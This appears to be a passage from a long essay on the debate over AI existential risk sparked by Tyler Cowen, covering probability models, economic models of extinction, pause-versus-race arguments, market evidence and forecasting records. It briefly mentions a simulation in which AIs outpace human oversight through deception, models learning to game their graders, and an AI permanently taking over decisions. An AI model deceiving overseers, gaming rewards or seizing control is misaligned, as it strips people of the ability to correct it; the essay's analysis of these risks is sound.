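*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) turns Carlsmith's six steps into an interactive model. Readers can enter their own probabilities or use those of researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median estimate of the risk was 9.15%, but their estimates differed enormously, and a few didn't accept the six steps at all. To account for this disagreement, the model fits a distribution to the estimates, which implies that about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17% and one in twenty above 27%. Readers can also include cruder considerations, such as the record of past technologies,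 and choose how much weight to give them.

They hoped a shared model would get people arguing about assumptions instead of taking sides. They describe a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, which had been stuck for decades. After somebody introduced a model, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. AI may be a harder case. They also mention an exercise in which superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) discussed AI risk with specialists. The two groups agreed on many predictions about AI but still disagreed about the danger, partly, it seems, because the forecasters distrusted long abstract arguments in general. It's hard to see which input to a model would represent that distrust.

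The form of the model also affects the answer. People who discussed Carlsmith's model with Martin and colleagues thought that its structure leans towards optimism, since catastrophe requires every step to happen and survival requires only one to fail. If catastrophe requires six things that are each 70% likely, its probability is about 12%. If survival requires six things that are each 70% likely, the probability of catastrophe is about 88%. The arithmetic doesn't show which description fits AI, and the discussants did not recommend simply switching to the pessimistic version.

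### Could any model have satisfied him?

After the EconTalk episode, Joe Brenton opened a market on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, on whether Cowen would agree by 15 October 2023 that somebody had developed an "actual mathematical model" of existential risk from AI. A yes bet would win only if Cowen said so publicly, and he does not seem to have done so. One reader of *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AIs become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. By the reader's account, Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. That is fair, because the simulation assumes that deception overtakes oversight, and people who doubt the conclusion mostly doubt that premise. Others offered existing models of how soon AI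 might transform the economy, but those do not cover whether AI would kill people.

Brenton suggested that the model built on Carlsmith's steps might settle the market. Sammy Martin replied, in *All of Joe Brenton's Comments + Replies*, that it plausibly did describe how the world is supposed to end, as a chain of causes. He thought one could use detailed models for the technical links, such as when capable systems will arrive, and ask experts about the others, as one would about the chance of a war over Taiwan. He pointed out that the COVID models also used equations for the spread of the virus but relied largely on judgement for the public's response. Somebody answered that economists don't regard a survey of experts as a model, and that Cowen would want to see the incentives of the laboratories, the regulators and the AIs themselves.

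Cowen's comparison with COVID is weakest on data. Epidemiologists had earlier epidemics to learn from and new case counts every day. One commenter imagined someone claiming, ten million years ago, that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths, and asked what a model of that claim, testable against data, would have looked like. The two animals lived on different continents, and a sloth would have won a fight. There was no trend to extrapolate, and anyone who brought up weapons would have been speculating. I find this a persuasive reason not to expect such a model for the whole sequence of events leading to doom, but some steps can be tested. For instance, people can test whether training teaches models to game their graders without waiting to see whether such models take over.

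Yudkowsky, whom Cowen singled out on the podcast, does not seem to have answered the demand directly. Some of his own readers wanted something similar. One commented on *Eliezer on the Lunar Society podcast*, a post about another interview, that they wished he had spent the time on a coherent paper with definitions and references that people could cite and attack.

### Economists put the risk in by hand

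Economists have since published models of AI and extinction, including Charles Jones of Stanford in *The A.I. Dilemma* (*American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024). In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year for as long as people use it, and each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. People can stop whenever they like and keep what they have gained. If they stop after *T* years, their expected welfare is exp(−0.01*T*) × *u*(*c*), where exp(−0.01*T*) is the chance that they are still alive and *u*(*c*) is their satisfaction with the consumption they have reached.

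Another year of 10% growth is worth a 1% risk of extinction if the extra consumption is worth more than 1% of everything people have to lose. This holds as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what a person consumes in a year. Jones starts from a ratio of about six. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, the ratio takes 40 years to reach ten, by which time people are about 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If satisfaction levels off faster (a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), they stop after about four and a half years, having run a risk of about 4%. A modest change in how much people value extra riches therefore greatly changes the risk they would accept.

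Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume an AI that does every economically valuable job better than people and then permanently takes over the important decisions. In their best case, the AI is benevolent and runs an automated economy that grows about as fast as computing hardware, historically 20 to 30% a year. In the bad cases, humanity dies out immediately or some time later. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a lot to lower the risk, even when it is small. If nothing can bring the risk down to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop such an AI. That preference can reverse only if satisfaction has no upper limit, as with Jones's logarithmic utility function, and even then the planner would pay a remarkable amount for safety.

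Both models have the explicit assumptions that Cowen asked for, but neither sets out the "basic mechanics and interlocking pieces" of the catastrophe itself, which he also wanted. Jones takes the 1% a year as given. Growiec and Prettner explain why they expect a takeover, but only in prose, before the equations start. They argue that firms that keep slow human decision-makers will lose to firms that don't, and that training on human feedback may produce agents that pursue reward by any means. Their model estimates how much avoiding a given risk is worth, so it gives a reader who puts the risk at one in a million no reason to change that figure.

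### The missing papers

Jones's article shows that a leading journal will print work on the subject. But by November 2025, seven journals had rejected Growiec's paper with Prettner without sending it to reviewers, as Growiec (2025) recounts in *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*. One of them was Futures, whose editors said the topic was outside their scope. When another journal sent it out, a referee complained that the probabilities were highly subjective and had no empirical support. Growiec replied that they had to be subjective, because there are no past cases of humanity losing control of a superhuman AI and dying out, and that the main result didn't depend on any particular probability. Elsewhere he adds that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups, and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish. A version of the paper from April 2026 thanks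 two reviewers and an editor, so it has evidently got further since.

This author's account of his own rejections fits what others say, though such accounts are not the best evidence and journals turn down most of what they receive. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Some on the alignment side were reluctant too. Readers commenting on *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post urging alignment researchers to write for academics, said forums were better than journals because criticism arrives within hours and in public. They also said that mathematical rigour is a separate matter from where a paper appears, which is true but doesn't explain why so little of the forum writing was mathematical.

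Cowen asked what a young person should infer from the missing papers. The fair answer in 2023 was that the people most worried about AI had mostly written for one another, and that journals had given them little reason to do otherwise. That justifies some distrust of a figure like 80%, which had not faced criticism that might have changed it. The lack of papers is much weaker evidence that the risk is low, because they would probably have been missing even if the risk were high.

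## Should AI development go ahead when the odds are unknown?

Cowen's case for going ahead with AI doesn't depend on the danger being small. In his March 2023 post, he raises the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land safely. He answers that people can't avoid upheaval, because the long calm is ending anyway. They can only choose whether to have AI's benefits along with it, and if they do nothing they may "quite possibly get nothing in return".

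On Marginal Revolution, Cowen argued that America was ahead in AI and that waiting would only bring a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He thought an international agreement was out of reach, since governments couldn't revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. He also asked what kind of civilisation turns away from more intelligence, and Mowshowitz answered that one that wants to survive would. Mowshowitz was happy to make people more intelligent but objected to building alien minds that nobody knew how to control.

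Mowshowitz agreed that stasis wasn't possible, and he had no hope of preventing GPT-5. But he wouldn't board a plane with an unknown chance of landing safely, or even a 90% chance. If everyone had to fly eventually, he would work on aeroplane safety first. That work helps only if people can make the plane safer before it flies, and Cowen doubts that they can make AI much safer until they see more of it. If Cowen is right, stopping early would teach people little, but they would then have a reason to move slowly through the stages at which they do learn something, rather than simply go ahead.

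### A break-even example

Simple arithmetic shows how much Cowen's point about stasis can matter. Suppose the future is worth 1 without advanced AI, 1.5 if AI goes well and 0 if it ends in ruin. If the risk of ruin is *r*, going ahead is worth (1 − *r*) × 1.5 on average. If waiting is perfectly safe, going ahead is better only when *r* is below 33%. If waiting carries a 10% risk of its own, perhaps from a war or pandemic that AI would have prevented, then waiting is worth 0.9 and going ahead is better when *r* is below 40%. Cowen's point therefore raises the limit on acceptable risk, but somebody still has to judge whether the actual risk is below it.

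Ten per cent is also a high risk to attribute to a short delay. In 2018 Cowen estimated a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange in 30 years. At that rate, the chance would take about 60 years to reach 10%, and most such exchanges would probably not end civilisation. He could name other dangers, but they would have to be large to justify refusing a delay of two or three years.

The example also assumes that waiting means never building AI, which Cowen thinks impossible. If waiting only means building AI later, the factor of 1.5 appears on both sides and cancels. Suppose the delay carries a 10% risk and the later AI, after more safety work, a 20% risk. The chance of getting through both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so going ahead now is better only if its risk is below 28%. The inevitability of AI, which Cowen offers as a reason to proceed, lowers the maximum acceptable risk here, because people who wait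 give up only the benefits they miss in the meantime.

All of this assumes a single decision-maker who chooses once, knows the probabilities and wants the best average result. Cowen could reject any of these assumptions, and he might also say that a multiplier of 1.5 is far too low because growth compounds. If AI raised growth from 2% to 2.5% a year, the economy would be 1.5 times as large as otherwise after about 83 years and more than four times as large after three centuries. If the multiplier were 4 and waiting were safe, the ceiling on acceptable risk would be 75%. But a person with four times the income isn't obviously four times better off, and in Jones's model the acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer.

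Cowen could also refuse to give a value for *r*, arguing that the uncertainty is Knightian. A range of probabilities would then settle the matter only if the whole range lay above or below the ceiling. His best objection is probably that nobody is in a position to make the choice. He wrote that Americans had designed, or at least tolerated, a decentralised society so that it could take the plunge. The comparison would still apply to smaller decisions, such as whether a company should release a model or a government should pay for safety research.

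### Racing China

The argument about China lowers the value of waiting, since the alternative to American AI might be Chinese AI. Mowshowitz illustrated this with made-up numbers, a 50% chance that everyone dies if America builds AGI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it instead. On those odds, he argued, America should build it, even though that would be the most dangerous thing anyone had ever done. He could accept that conclusion "with heavy hearts", but he couldn't accept treating the 50% as undefined and therefore almost zero.

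Leopold Aschenbrenner conceded much more in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. He agreed that the good from AI would probably outweigh the bad, that nobody should put much weight on any specific scenario, and that America must beat China. Cowen had asked for historical reasoning, so Aschenbrenner drew on the Cold War. He thought of AGI as the most powerful weapon ever made, because it would be like having 100 million of the world's smartest researchers to help you build a bioweapon. In the early Cold War, stray geese nearly set off nuclear warning systems. He argued that such incidents should make people want reliable command and control over AGI, and that nobody yet knew how to achieve it.

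His own estimate of existential catastrophe was about 5% over the next 20 years, which he called "still scary high". He compared the AI debate to the early covid argument between people who wanted endless lockdowns and people who wanted to let the virus spread. Vaccines were a better answer than either, so he wanted an Operation Warp Speed for alignment, modelled on the American programme that sped up covid vaccines, with billion-dollar efforts and the best researchers in the field. He also wanted companies to let independent auditors test their models and to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until it passed safety checks.

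Aschenbrenner's call for a large alignment effort seems the most useful reply to Cowen, because it doesn't require the two of them to agree on a number. Such an effort is worth paying for whether the risk is 5% or 50%, and it reduces the risk itself. Cowen already supported alignment work, so they differ mainly over how urgent it is and how much of it there should be. The reply is weakest when a model fails its checks and a Chinese rival is close behind. Aschenbrenner allowed for a pause in a later crisis, but he thought America's lead gave it only limited time to spare, and he didn't want to use that time on the six-month pause that people were then proposing. He argued that companies would use those months to prepare larger training runs, and that alignment research was going too badly to gain much from them.

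He shared Cowen's doubts about treaties and gave a better reason for them than the failures of the United Nations. In the 1980s the superpowers could cut their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained either side little. A disarmament agreement is much less stable if everyone has almost nothing, or if the technology is changing fast, because a cheater can overtake the rest. He thought this applied to AI. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) adds that states wouldn't let rivals inspect their most advanced systems, and that nobody could force a large power to comply even if everyone could see it cheating.

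But a slowdown might not need a treaty at first. In November 2026 Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argued that the leading American companies could agree among themselves to pause for a month without losing the lead. A commenter pointed out that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on an index that combines many benchmarks, a score an American model had first passed on 23 April. That six-month gap leaves room for a one-month pause, though a benchmark gap may be a poor guide to military or economic advantage. A year-long pause would need some cooperation from China. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, makes reciprocal Chinese restraint a condition of any slowdown.

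Cowen's argument has nevertheless found support in Washington. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson answered that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Qi (2026) reported the exchange in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

### One dial for all progress

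In June 2023 Mowshowitz tried to explain why Cowen, whom he admires, kept making arguments about AI that Mowshowitz found bizarrely poor. He guessed that Cowen thought public debate couldn't handle nuance. On this view, AI, housing, energy and everything else are in effect controlled by a single "Dial of Progress". Talking about extinction turns the dial down for all of them, so people who favor progress should support it in public and leave safety to quiet private efforts. As evidence, Mowshowitz cited Cowen's comments on covid policy in March 2020 and a lecture in which Cowen said he was tired of talking about extinction risks.

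Mowshowitz half believes in the dial, and said he would turn it all the way up despite the risk from AI. He proposed a trade in which people worried about extinction would campaign harder for housing and energy, and spend less effort on public calls to slow AI. In return, people like Cowen might support private safety work and stop making bad arguments dismissing the danger.

Some of his readers doubted that there is only one dial. One thought the idea was a story people tell themselves to feel clever about shouting slogans. This reader argued that officials assumed during covid that nobody would follow a nuanced message, so they told the public that masks didn't work when they could have said that hospitals needed them first. Another reader pointed out that the dial exists partly because people act as if it does.

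A bigger problem with the theory as a reading of Cowen is that it gives him a hidden motive for views he had mostly published years earlier, when he had no campaign over AI to win. His record on covid doesn't fit it well either. Aschenbrenner recalled that Cowen had argued against simply letting the virus spread, backed many specific measures, and run Fast Grants, a programme that gave scientists money quickly. Mowshowitz could reply that Fast Grants and the funding for alignment are the sort of quiet effort his theory predicts, but then it is hard to see what Cowen could do that would count against it. Even if the theory were true, it would only explain why Cowen argues as he does and would not change how good his arguments are.

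### Asking the market

Cowen consults markets and experts instead of a personal probability. At a conference in 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AI wouldn't make the economy grow by 20% a year or more. Cowen said that interest rates and share prices looked "startlingly normal", and that Charles Jones, who had spoken there the day before, wasn't predicting very rapid growth. "Who am I to say different from the experts?" he asked. He said he trusts AI researchers on how capable AI will become, and people who study the spread of technologies on how long it will take to change the economy.

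They were discussing growth, and the rule fits his position less well if it is applied to doom. The median AI researcher in Grace's survey put the risk at 5 to 10%, which is hard to call distant. Cowen could say that these researchers are experts on building AI, not on how societies respond to it, but it isn't clear who the right experts would be. He also doesn't always defer to experts. When Patel pointed out that Jones's model implies explosive growth if AI adds enough workers, Cowen replied that the model relied too much on one factor.

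Market prices have a different defect as evidence about extinction, because an investor who correctly bets on it can't collect. Prices normally stay informative because investors can profit from correcting them, for example by selling a company's overpriced shares short and making money when the price falls.

Prices could still provide a little information. People who expect to be dead soon have less reason to save, so lenders would want higher interest. As a rough guide, each 1% of yearly extinction risk should add about one percentage point to interest rates. Aschenbrenner's 5% over 20 years would then add about a quarter of a point, too little to distinguish from ordinary movements. A risk of 33% over the same period would add about two points, which should be visible. Normal interest rates therefore suggest that investors don't expect doom soon. They are much weaker evidence that the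 investors are right, because someone who knows better can do little except borrow and spend, and banks limit how much anyone can borrow.

Cowen has also argued that people who fear AI should bet against the market. The journalist Tom Chivers replied that this would be a terrible idea because he expects AI to enrich the economy enormously, and that the bet would be pointless in the unlikely case that AI kills everyone. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen recommends spending five or ten thousand dollars a year on put options that pay out only if prices fall a long way. He argues that most bad scenarios include a period of great alarm when the owner could cash in the options, well before everyone dies. He suspects that people who worry about AI don't buy puts because deep down they think AI "really won't be that bad after all".

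That is a fair challenge to anyone who expects a slow and visible disaster, but a weaker one to people who expect a boom followed by a sudden loss of control. Suppose somebody estimates the chance of doom at about 1% a year and thinks that one such disaster in three would leave time to cash in and use the money. A disaster that left time would happen about once in 300 years, so for doom alone to justify buying a year's puts, they would have to return about 300 times their price. Puts also pay out in ordinary crashes, but the sellers already charge for those. If Cowen is right that nearly all the bad scenarios would leave time to use the money, the figure falls to about 100. In either case, a person could decline the trade without secretly being an optimist.

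Many people who worry about AI have bet on their views by buying shares rather than shorting them. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered Cowen that the investment advice he got from people worried about safety was mostly bullish, and that buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had paid off well. Cowen doesn't accept this answer, because shares can earn a normal return even when their owner is quite wrong. He is right that the profits don't confirm anything about doom, but they do suggest that people worried about AI saw early how fast it would advance.

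### The record of forecasts

Aschenbrenner had stressed that last point in 2023. He recalled that a year earlier Cowen had said Holden Karnofsky's forecasts of AGI made his head hurt, and he argued that progress had since proved Cowen too sceptical. He added that the people who had foreseen this progress were often the ones building the systems, and that many of them were worried about alignment. He was therefore unimpressed by the repeated claim that nobody can predict such things.

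The record since then mostly supports him on the speed of AI. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

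These errors don't refute Cowen, who had said that people can foresee the short-term effects of a technology only imperfectly. Most forecasters in the same article expected no large effect on employment or national output by now, and there has been none, which gives some support to his view that AI will spread through the economy slowly.

The scores mainly weaken the authority of superforecasters on p(doom). Superforecasters tend to be less worried about extinction than AI specialists are, but they have underestimated how fast AI would progress, and estimates of the danger depend partly on that speed. They could still be right about the danger if fast progress turns out to be manageable. Likewise, company leaders could be good at predicting their own products and bad at predicting whether anyone will lose control of them. Todd could score forecasts about benchmarks and revenue because the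 results came in, but nobody will ever be able to mark a forecast of extinction as correct. Each year of survival is only weak evidence against a risk that people expect from systems not yet built.

### Cowen since 2023

Cowen has become more impressed by AI but not more alarmed about it. He told Patel that it had progressed faster than he expected and would raise annual growth by about half a percentage point. Health care, education, government and the non-profit sector make up about half the American economy, and he thought they would take perhaps 30 years to use AI well or be replaced. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a talk in which he repeated the growth estimate and called AI the "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis. In May 2026 he told an audience in New York that AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment,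 and that the hard part would be adjusting. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought well-paid lawyers, consultants and financiers had the most to lose.

Cowen has hardly changed his view on whether to slow AI development. On its *Tyler Cowen* page, The Free Press summarizes his March 2026 column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* as saying that government may be tempted to brake but "our enemies won't". That summer, a friend asked him what could stop or significantly slow AI, and he answered in another Free Press column, "Not much." Both columns came before Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but they suggest that Cowen would disagree with it.

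Cowen gives no probability of catastrophe in any of these remarks. His August post about put options is about what the worriers do with their money, and it doesn't address the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. The closest he comes to a number is his half point of growth, which he told Patel would make an enormous difference over 30 or 40 years. Like his 2023 expectation that the good would outweigh the bad, this is the kind of forecast he said nobody was good at making. It also assumes that the economy will survive. He may mean it only as a forecast of what happens if nothing goes badly wrong, but then it doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe is.
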